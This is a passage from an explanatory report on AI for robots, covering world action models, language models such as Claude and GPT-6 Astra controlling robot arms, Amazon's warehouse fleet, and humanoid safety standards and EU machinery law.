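‖v_A − (A − ε_A)‖² + λ‖v_Z − (Z − ε_Z)‖²

Here v_A and v_Z are the network's predictions for the movements and the frames, ε_A and ε_Z are the noise, and λ sets how much the video error counts. Suppose a change to the network lowers the video error by 0.10, perhaps by predicting the wallpaper more accurately, but raises the movement error by 0.02. With λ = 1, the total error falls by 0.08, so the change counts as an improvement in training. With λ = 0.1, the total rises by 0.01, so it counts as a step backwards. Developers have to choose λ by experiment, because predicting the video better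 doesn't always improve control of the robot.

DreamZero refines the video frames and the movements together, which helps them match. If the robot could pick up the jug with either arm, a system with two poorly connected networks might predict a video of the left arm picking it up but movements for the right arm.

### What happens at run time

DreamZero works in a loop:

1. The computer receives the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction.
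2. It starts with random noise for both the future frames and the movements, and refines them together.
3. The robot carries out the movements. On a two-armed robot, a chunk has 48 of them and lasts 1.6 seconds.
4. Real camera images replace the predicted frames in the model's memory, and the computer uses them for the next prediction.

The fourth step is important because errors in generated video normally build up, since each new frame depends on the flawed ones before it. But a robot can check its predictions against its cameras every second or two.

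Generating video is slow, however. In a simple set-up on one graphics chip, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues wanted to cut that 5.7 seconds to less than about 0.2. They split the work between two chips, reused intermediate results that hardly changed, and stored numbers at lower precision. They also retrained the model to choose good movements while the predicted video was still noisy, so that one round of refinement was enough. Together, these changes cut the time to 0.15 seconds on NVIDIA's GB200 hardware. On the older H100, the reported speed-up was less than tenfold, which implies a time of about 0.6 seconds.

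Another problem, according to *ZimaBlue* (2026), is that many of these models predict video and movements over the same short period, although a useful plan may cover many seconds and a slipping grip needs immediate correction. DreamZero computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving, but this doesn't help the robot react any faster during the current chunk.

### DreamZero against VLAs

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings from 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They chose to record varied activities instead of repeating a few tasks. They then tested the model in new places with new objects. On tasks of a kind found in the training data, it earned 62.2% of the points, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA, which had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. On ten tasks absent from the training data, such as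 ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5% and the VLA 16.3%. Each score comes from 80 trials.

These scores include partial credit, so they overstate how often the robot finished. The VLAs often got points for reaching towards an object and trying to grasp it, whatever the instruction was. In a separate test of unfamiliar tasks on a one-armed robot, DreamZero completed 9 of its 40 trials, while two VLAs completed 5 and 3 of theirs. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

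The researchers also added 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video from another robot, without any motor commands. This raised the score on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms, which is good evidence that the model can learn about a task from video alone.

### Training on video or predicting it

Video could help in two ways. Training on it may help the network learn how things move, or the robot may benefit from predicting a specific future to aim for while it acts. Yuan and colleagues tested these effects separately in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with more than 50 two-armed tasks. Their model, Fast-WAM, trains on video but doesn't predict future video when it controls the robot. It succeeded in 91.8% of trials, slightly more than two versions that did make predictions. Without video training, success fell to 83.8%, so the failure rate roughly doubled. Skipping prediction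 also made Fast-WAM over four times faster than existing models that generate video first.

Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) found in *iWAM* that this result doesn't hold on new tasks, so generating video at run time isn't always a waste of computing power. They trained Fast-WAM and a version that predicts future frames on the same data, with the same 5-billion-parameter video model, and tested both on three real tasks absent from the training data. The version with predictions succeeded in 80.0% of 60 trials and Fast-WAM in 13.3%. In a task that involved putting three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM put in at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. It also sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

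The two studies are compatible because RoboTwin tests tasks that the policies have trained on. A policy that has seen enough similar situations can manage without predicting the future, but in an unfamiliar situation it may need a specific prediction to work towards. The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Kapoor and colleagues trained the video model first and the movements afterwards, predicting the future raised success only from 51.3% to 54.4% on another benchmark, where they changed objects, positions and instructions.

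Kapoor and colleagues also propose a compromise called iWAM, which runs the video model once and passes its internal numbers to the network that chooses the movements, without producing any frames. During training, those numbers correspond to the future that actually followed, so they carry information about one outcome. In simulation, iWAM came close to the success rate of full prediction with about one sixth of the delay.

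### FLUX 3 Action, Praxis-1 and Dream-1

Companies that make image and video generators have begun to adapt them for robots. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes an open-weight world action model with 7 billion parameters, built on a model trained on video, images and audio. The company tested it on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. The table compares it with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, DreamZero and GR00T N1.6, and with π0.5. The last column gives the computing time on a B200, a data-centre chip.

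| Model | Type | Parameters | Success rate | Time to compute one second of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 7 billion | 42.2% | 48 ms |
| FLUX 3 Action, fastest version | World action model | 7 billion | 37.9% | 15 ms |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% | 150 ms |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% | 32 ms |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% | – |
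| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% | – |

The company gives a standard error of 0.36 percentage points for FLUX 3 Action, which corresponds to almost 19,000 independent trials, so chance can't explain its lead. But the table doesn't show that predicting video always helps, because DreamZero did worse than π0.5, which is two versions older than π0.7, and a VLA with closed weights reached 33.3%. The best model failed more than half the time.

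The speed advantage also depends on how much of each chunk the robot uses. π0.5 and the fastest version of FLUX 3 Action both take about 32 milliseconds to compute a chunk, but π0.5's chunk covers one second and FLUX 3 Action's covers 2.13 seconds. If both robots discard the rest of the chunk after half a second and compute a new one, the advantage disappears.

Runway built another open-weight world action model, *Praxis-1*, from its own video generator to control real robots. Members of the DreamZero team founded Dream Labs, which had $90 million in funding when it released Dream-1 in October 2026. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), Dream-1 can control many two-armed robots that have simple grippers, without any data from those robots. The company demonstrates it on 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and on several real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released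 18 years ago. Test users at 12 sites tried it on tasks such as folding a box and lifting a test tube from a rack.

Developers usually have to record new data for each robot, so this could make cheap robots useful much sooner. However, the company describes the simulated examples as "picked", so they can't establish a success rate. It also speeds up the videos, so a job that lasts 15 seconds in a clip at eight times normal speed really takes two minutes. At Dream-1's starting price of $3 an hour, those two minutes would cost 10 cents, so the slow pace may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

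### Convincing videos of the wrong future

Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to the predicted video. The robot usually did what the video showed, but the video was wrong. For example, the video might show water landing in the glass when the jug is two centimetres too far to the left. A robot that follows this prediction will pour water on the table. An engineer can watch the predicted video afterwards and find the mistake, which is harder with a model that outputs only movements.

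DreamZero's developers conclude that better video generators will make better robots, and their larger video model produced better movements than a smaller one. But people mostly judge video generators by how realistic their video looks. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) cites evidence that the leading generators model physics poorly and that realistic-looking video doesn't correlate with accurate physics. A company could therefore improve its generator for film-makers without making it more useful for robot tasks such as pouring water.

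Humanoids add another difficulty, because the layer that keeps them balanced can change a movement after the policy has chosen it. If the robot leans back to avoid falling, its hand ends up somewhere else and the predicted scene is wrong. In *HWAM*, Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, along with each command, the position the body would actually reach. Their humanoid succeeded at picking up candy 70.6% of the time with this model, compared with 43.3% with Fast-WAM.

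VLAs also remain competitive on familiar tasks. *Physical AI* notes that π0.5 did better than Fast-WAM at folding real towels, even when Fast-WAM predicted the future before acting. AWS reports that Telexistence, which makes robots for shops, uses VLAs in the robots it deploys today.

### What FAR-1 predicts

Amazon's robotics laboratory, Frontier AI & Robotics, presented FAR-1 in December 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that FAR-1 has 62 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as FLUX 3 Action. About 60 billion belong to a network that uses only some of its parts for each input, which saves computing time. The rest turn images into a form the network can process and convert its output back into images.

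FAR-1 can predict future camera images, so it can serve as a world model. It also produces masks, which mark each object's pixels, and depth maps, which give the distance to every point. A robot reaching into a crowded bin could use a mask to tell two overlapping packages apart and a depth map to find the one on top. Robots often use a separate program for each of these jobs, and Amazon wants one model to do them all. FAR-1 takes less than 200 milliseconds to produce a short answer of 34 tokens from a new camera image.

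In Amazon's tests, FAR-1 scored 58.1 at finding and outlining objects named in words, compared with 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialist model from Meta. The company also reports that FAR-1 does better at both handling objects and navigation than the vision-language models that several robot systems rely on. Better perception should help a robot, but a higher score for outlining objects doesn't measure how many more packages the robot will pick up. Le Monde Informatique describes FAR-1 as a base for developers to build navigation and manipulation systems. Such systems also need a part that turns FAR-1's predictions into movements.

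Amazon's rollout so far covers about 500 production robots, or 0.05% of its roughly one million robots. A tenfold expansion planned for 2027 would bring the share to about 0.5%.

### A million robots that mostly carry things

Most of Amazon's robots move shelves, carts or packages across a warehouse floor. According to The Robot Report, the main types include Hercules, which lifts and carries up to 567 kilograms of stock; Titan, which carries up to 1,134 kilograms; and Pegasus, which has a small conveyor on top for single packages. These robots don't need to predict how a bag will crumple. When one brings a shelf to a person, the person does the harder job of picking up the items.

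Amazon does use a learned model, DeepFleet, to coordinate this traffic. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that DeepFleet predicts how mobile robots will affect one another's movements. It helps to assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and makes the fleet 10% more efficient. If that gain applied to all million robots, it would be like adding 100,000 more. For now, DeepFleet probably helps Amazon's deliveries more than a model that predicts camera images does.

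Proteus, which The Robot Report calls Amazon's first true autonomous mobile robot, can move safely around employees. In June 2026 Amazon presented an upgraded version that responds to conversational prompts, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Proteus is now easier to instruct, but its job is still to move things from one place to another.

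Amazon also wants to train new robots on data from its existing ones, according to Łysoń (2026) in *Amazon ma już milion robotów*. A million robots can record an enormous amount of data, but Goldberg's objection to factory data applies here too, because most of it would show the same few motions. Recordings from shelf-carrying robots could help a lot in training a new robot to drive through a warehouse, but they would be of little use for training it to pick up a bag of rice, which takes recordings from robots with arms.

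### Blue Jay and the step to routine use

Blue Jay was meant to do more of this work with arms. Amazon announced it on its website in October 2025 as a system that coordinates several robotic arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology would continue to support employees. The note gives no reason, so it's unclear whether the arms were unreliable, too expensive or a poor fit for the buildings. But Amazon stopped using the system even though it owned the warehouses, employed the staff and knew the packages.

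Failures that hardly matter in a trial can become expensive in routine use. The table shows how many people would be needed at any moment to clear up failures, assuming each robot handles 165 items an hour, the rate quoted for Ultra's packing robots, and each failure takes a person 30 seconds to clear up.

| Success rate per item | 10 robots | 5,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 people | 688 people |
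| 99% | 0.14 people | 69 people |
| 99.9% | 0.01 people | 7 people |

In a trial with ten robots and a 90% success rate, one or two engineers, who would probably be there anyway, could handle the failures. With 5,000 robots, the same success rate would require a large workforce to help the machines. The robots also have to cost less than the people or simpler machines they replace, even in a busy week when every delay holds up the next stage. The number of interventions per thousand items would be better evidence that this works than a bigger fleet, which would show that Amazon expects it to work.

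## Claude and GPT-6 at the controls of a robot

The robot policies described so far were all trained on examples of movement. Claude, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, are general-purpose models that people mostly use for writing, research and programming, but they can also control a robot. To move a cup to a shelf, for example, the model can write and run a program. It can also issue each movement itself, checking a new camera image after each one, or call a specialised policy such as π0.5 as a tool and step in when something goes wrong.

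### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and let only one team use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how each team tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own programs to steer the robot, and finally tried to make it fetch the ball by itself.

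The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot's camera and lidar, where much of the online advice was wrong. The other team gave up too early on the easiest way to connect and needed a hint from the organisers, but it then wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude. The team with Claude wrote nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also misjudged how far its robot would travel in five seconds and nearly drove it into the other team's table. With only two teams, some of the difference could come from the people on them.

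Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in a second post titled *Project Fetch*, report how Claude did alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered a prompt and approved commands. Claude Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The older Claude model from the first experiment, working alone, couldn't get past connecting to the robot.

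Claude Opus 4.7 still couldn't bring the ball back. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering the robot by hand had managed to bring the ball back after some practice, by watching where it rolled and correcting the next nudge. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, which showed that the robot could do it. The tasks Claude did quickly were mostly ordinary software work, and none required it to control the robot's legs directly.

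### Programs for arms and legs

A robot arm needs more precise programs. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for one arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. Claude wrote a program, ran it in the simulator, read the result and revised the program until it worked or further attempts seemed pointless. It found a working program for 84.9% of the 120 tasks. On another benchmark, it never managed to insert a peg into a hole.

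The simulator gave Claude the exact position of every object and let it start again after each failure. Claude would have neither advantage in a real kitchen, so the result mainly shows that it can work out a sequence of movements. That ability is still useful for producing simulated demonstrations to train other policies.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to control robots. Some models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for the whole test, which lasted nearly two seconds. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. When the models had to issue each arm movement themselves, using camera images, they completed 0 to 5.5% of LIBERO tasks.

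Coarse movements are easier for a language model to issue. In *RACAS* (Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues, 2026), language models chose from a short list of named actions, such as moving forwards. The same system found targets with a wheeled robot, a jointed limb and an underwater vehicle. For each new robot, the researchers only had to describe it, its actions and the task in words.

### GPT-6 Astra, one movement at a time

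GPT-6 Astra does much better than the models in Anthropic's tests at controlling an arm directly. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, ran more than 2,000 trials with it, without any specialised robot policy. The model works in a loop with five tools:

1. Observe returns the camera images and the state of the robot. It can also bring back earlier observations.
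2. Reference loads a demonstration, if the researchers have supplied one.
3. Act moves the gripper by a chosen distance and angle, and opens or closes it. An ordinary controller works out the joint movements, then returns new images and any remaining position error.
4. Status checks whether the task is complete. In simulation it uses the benchmark's own success rule.
5. Finish ends the attempt.

The model repeats the third step until it judges the task complete or runs out of steps. With the default settings, one decision can move the gripper up to about 10 centimetres. The table compares the results on five established benchmarks with those of a strong trained policy.

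| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO tasks with changes in layout, camera position, lighting or wording | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 tasks for two arms, in varied scenes | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | 8 tasks that depend on touch, such as plugging in an HDMI cable | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | 42 tasks that test memory, precision, long jobs, unfamiliar conditions and open-ended instructions | 26.9% | 19.3% |
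| RoboCasa GR1 | 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid with fingered hands | 19.0% | 60.5% |

These are impressive results for a model that nobody fine-tuned for the tests. Zhou and colleagues call the results zero-shot, but GPT-6 Astra received demonstrations of the tasks, including video frames, written steps and recorded movements. In a smaller test on five hard LIBERO-Plus tasks, such demonstrations raised its success rate from 64% to 86%, while video frames alone made no difference. Fast-WAM, which trained on RoboTwin's tasks, scored higher on that benchmark, reaching 91.8% under its own test conditions.

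The researchers also built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, with familiar objects and simple goals but difficult geometry. For example, the robot has to carry a long bar through a narrow opening or stand a book upright in a slot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 4 of 36 scenes without demonstrations and in half of them with demonstrations.

On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 10 of 25 trials (40%) without a demonstration and 20 of 25 (80%) after one demonstration of a similar task. It put a block in a bowl every time, but without a demonstration it never grasped a mango that was too long for the gripper and had a peach beside it. With only 25 trials, the margin of error on the 40% is about 19 percentage points either way.

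### A cup poured and a block stuck

One of the real tasks was to move the contents of a cup into a drawer. The gripper couldn't reach inside the cup, so the robot had to pick up the cup and tip it. Without an example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes kept trying to grasp the objects inside. After one example, it poured in all five trials. In one of them it emptied two objects into the drawer in a single pour, which the example hadn't shown, so the model had adapted what it learned about pouring rather than just replaying the recorded movements.

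Another task was to put a block into a cup barely larger than the block. In one failed attempt, GPT-6 Astra grasped the block correctly but then turned the wrist inwards until a joint reached its limit, so the arm could no longer turn the block to fit the cup. Each movement looked reasonable when the model chose it, but the model had not checked whether the next one would still be possible. It made a similar mistake in simulation when it opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, and the open drawer kept the arm from reaching the bowl.

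Small errors in judging distance cause other failures. In three examples where the model had to estimate an object's distance, its average error was between 2 and 4 centimetres. That is small enough for dropping a can into a basket but far too large for plugging in a charger.

Touch can make up for some of this. On five UniVTAC tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone, 30% with added images from touch sensors, and 50% when it received the measured forces as text. When inserting an HDMI plug, for example, it treated a rising force as a sign that the plug was blocked, corrected its position and continued when the force fell. This supports Brooks's view that touch matters, although the model could use the readings without fine-tuning for these tasks.

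### Forty seconds per decision

GPT-6 Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes to attempt a LIBERO-Plus task and 28.4 minutes to attempt a RoboDojo task. In the researchers' smaller LIBERO-Plus tests, an attempt took about 20 to 35 decisions. At that rate, each LIBERO-Plus decision would take around 13 to 23 seconds.

The model spends most of this time reasoning. At every decision, it processes new images along with the history of the attempt, then generates its reasoning one token at a time before giving the movement. π0.7 skips the written reasoning for each movement and computes one second of motion in 38 to 127 milliseconds.

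The delay is a bigger problem when the model controls legs. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, the model attempted a simulated obstacle course five times and never reached the end. One 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulator paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen long before the second call. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a robot's legs directly takes about 83 decisions a second, while the models they tested could make only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first.

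### More steps, real robots and a burnt egg

GPT-6 Astra's score on RoboDojo depends heavily on how much help it gets. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model after it had studied the benchmark's demonstrations and written itself notes, reference movements and small programs. When allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, it succeeded 81.9% of the time, roughly three times as often as with the usual limit. Many of its failures under the usual limit were therefore unfinished attempts, and with more steps it could often correct its mistakes. However, an average attempt with the longer limit took over three hours.

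Extra attempts do no damage in a simulator, but on a real robot they can break objects and overheat motors. The same researchers tried GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots without demonstrations, usually with an hour per trial. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

GPT-6 Astra also had to put a flower in a vase using a two-armed robot. The hand holding the stem blocked its own camera's view of the opening, so the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase, then inserted the flower. Demonstrations rarely include such a movement, because a human operator usually watches the scene directly and doesn't need to move a camera.

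The researchers also built a simulated apartment in which time continues while the model reasons. In one run, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but about 90 seconds passed before it did so, and the egg was charred. In another run, it left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table.

### How newer models compare

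*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. The models had the same tools and no task-specific hints. The table shows the average share of steps completed, not success rates. Paimon is the trained policy with the highest overall score.

| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Changed conditions | Overall |
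|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 89.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6% | 82.5% | 46.7% | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 78.3% | 45.9% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5% | 77.7% | 40.0% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 69.4% | 38.8% | 73.4% | 66.9% |

Controlling a robot directly is clearly not unique to GPT-6 Astra. All four general models did worst at general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and inserting. They also scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps, though they were good at stacking blocks. (Gemini 4 Argon used a lower reasoning setting than the others, so its scores may understate what it can do.)

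Huang and colleagues trace most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to hold or use an object. In a separate case, written advice on how to grip a pot helped, which suggests that the models sometimes lack practical knowledge that a person could supply in writing.

### General models that supervise a robot policy

A hybrid combines a general model's knowledge with a policy's trained movements. In Galbot's main version, π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 movements. GPT-6 Astra looks at the proposal and either lets the robot carry out the first part or replaces it with a short correction.

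The company tested this on ten RoboDojo tasks, mostly those hardest for π0.5. The hybrid succeeded in 24 of 50 trials and GPT-6 Astra alone in 13. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the hybrid's movements, so the general model contributed mainly by stepping in at the right moments. The hybrid was much better at folding clothes and building a tower, while GPT-6 Astra alone was better at sorting objects into categories.

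On simpler tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials alone and 46 of 50 with the policy π0.5. That difference could be due to chance, but GPT-6 Astra clearly didn't need the policy. π0.5 alone, which had no training data from the benchmark, succeeded in only 18. The policy helped much more with simulated hands with fingers, where adding it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 16.6% of the points to 61.6%. π0.5 alone scored 44.2%.

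*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares several ways of dividing the work on RoboDojo, with the usual step limit and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the benchmark:

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens used by GPT-6 Astra (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 moves unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra checks π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
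| GPT-6 Astra alone, with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Notes and checking combined | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Giving π0.5 better instructions didn't help, so planning was not the main problem. The robot succeeded more often when GPT-6 Astra checked its movements beforehand. The researchers estimate the cost at about a dollar per million tokens, which made the most reliable set-up by far the most expensive.

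Supervision can also do harm. Berman and colleagues found that a policy lost most of its value when older models supervised it, and that even with the best supervisors it did somewhat worse overall than on its own. The strongest models did help on tasks the policy couldn't do alone.

### General progress or more robot data?

These results may mean that physical skill will come with general progress in AI. Ilie and colleagues note that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics abilities. The best model in Anthropic's July tests completed 5.5% of LIBERO tasks by direct control. By October, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 64% of the time on five hard LIBERO-Plus tasks, even without demonstrations. That increase is too large to dismiss, although the tasks and tools differed.

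However, OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained GPT-6 Astra. If the training included a lot of robot data, the jump would instead support the view that fine control needs its own data.

*A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test with open models, using a version of RoboTwin 2.0 without demonstrations. A general model with 9 billion parameters succeeded 8.2% of the time, and a model from the same family with 397 billion parameters, 44 times as many, succeeded 9.0% of the time. Training the smaller model on more than 5,000 hours of recordings from robots and handheld grippers raised its success rate to 17.8%.

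Robot data alone wasn't enough either. π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had also trained on large amounts of it, but succeeded only 1.4% and 2.0% of the time in this unfamiliar simulator. Guo and colleagues had turned their recordings into written steps such as "move x +5.0" and mixed in ordinary questions about images so that the model would keep its general abilities. How a model learns from robot data may matter as much as the amount.

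General models can also produce some of the data. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a general model a translucent preview of the robot in its intended position. Before the robot moves, a planner checks whether the arm can reach that position, which could catch mistakes like the turned wrist in the block task. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on records of the system at work raised that model's success rate on tasks unlike those in its training from 1.7% to 43.3%.

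The evidence so far suggests that general progress in AI models helps more than specialised training with deciding what to do and moving rigid objects slowly. Specialised training seems to help more with controlling fingers, tight insertions and anything that requires quick reactions. If a model needs 20 seconds to decide, better general knowledge won't let it catch a slipping cup.

Hybrids make the disagreement less important in practice. If general progress mainly improves judgement, a robot can benefit from a better supervisor without any new recordings. Fine control may need its own data, but a general model can call a policy already trained on that data, such as the downloadable π0. The range of physical tasks a general model can do therefore depends partly on the robots and policies it can use, and could grow suddenly when it gains access to a better one.

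The policy still limits what a hybrid can do with its hands. In Galbot's tests with fingered hands, a dropped object sometimes landed in a position that π0.5 couldn't handle. GPT-6 Astra then had to work out a new grasp by itself, and often failed to pick the object up.

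## Injuries, harmful orders and security flaws

When GPT-6 Astra dropped objects in Galbot's tests with fingered hands, nobody could be hurt because the tests ran in a simulator. A real robot can hit a bystander by accident. It can also injure someone while working as designed, if a person gives it a harmful order or an intruder takes control of it.

### Deaths in factories and a lawsuit about a humanoid

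In 1979 a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, probably the first person to die this way. A study of US workplace records found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, about 1.6 a year. Most involved robots fixed in one place, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Factory robots usually work behind fences, so maintenance is one of the few times a person comes within reach. Companies now want humanoids to work without fences, which would remove much of that protection.

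There is little public evidence about injuries from humanoid robots. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure called the allegations false and said it had fired Gruendel for poor performance. Even if the complaint is accurate, it shows how strong the robots are but not how often they injure people.

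### From force limits to speed limits

The main safety standard for factory arms is ISO 10218, which the international standards body last revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. A robot that pins someone's chest against a wall may press with up to 140 newtons. In a brief impact, where the person can move away, the limit is 280 newtons.

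Pressure has its own limit because the shape of the contact surface affects how concentrated a force is. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 280 newtons per square centimetre through a hard corner of half a square centimetre. The higher pressure is more than twice the limit for the breastbone.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact:

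½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μk)

Here v is the robot's speed, F the force limit and k the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ is 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where m₁ is the effective mass of the body part and m₂ that of the moving part of the robot. For the chest, the specification uses an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the arm's moving mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and the highest permitted speed is 0.63 metres per second. An impact at that speed has an energy of 1.6 joules. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy and raises the force to 560 newtons.

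A lighter arm can therefore move faster within the same limit. However, the formula applies only to impacts with a blunt surface, so a slow arm can still be dangerous if its hand is holding a knife.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

When something goes wrong with a factory arm, the usual safe response is to cut power to its motors. Brakes then lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so it falls if the motors lose power. Locking its joints doesn't solve this, because a rigid body can still topple.

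If the 61-kilogram Figure 03 collapsed and its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 480 joules (61 × 9.8 × 0.8), 300 times the energy in the chest example. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but even a small part could exceed the limit.

A humanoid therefore has to lower itself before it cuts power to its motors. Agility Robotics, a US company, takes this approach with Digit 5, which it introduced in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

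This should prevent many falls onto people, but only if the sensors detect the person and the motors keep working until the robot is down. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, though, so most of those hours provide little evidence of how safe the new Digit is beside people. A robot with arms on a broad wheeled base avoids most of the problem but can't climb stairs.

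### European law arrives before the standards

Existing standards don't cover balancing robots well. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is likely around mid-2028.

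The new standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public. Household robots come under ISO 13482. A new edition of that standard was awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). China also has a draft plan to complete at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

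The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, before ISO 25785-1 is ready. It requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A power failure must not create a hazard, and a machine must be stable enough not to fall over. A walking humanoid can hardly meet all these requirements perfectly. The regulation allows a stop that leaves the motors powered, if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. If current technology cannot achieve a goal, manufacturers must get as close as possible. Until the standards appear, each manufacturer will have to argue for itself that its robot comes close enough.

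The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A policy that folds towels isn't a safety component if a separate system limits the arm's speed and force. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep safety functions out of the learned model.

In July 2026 the EU changed how its AI rules apply to machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. The Machinery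 Regulation already requires some autonomous machines to keep a year of data on safety decisions, but only for national authorities that ask for it, so the forklift's driver might never see the record.

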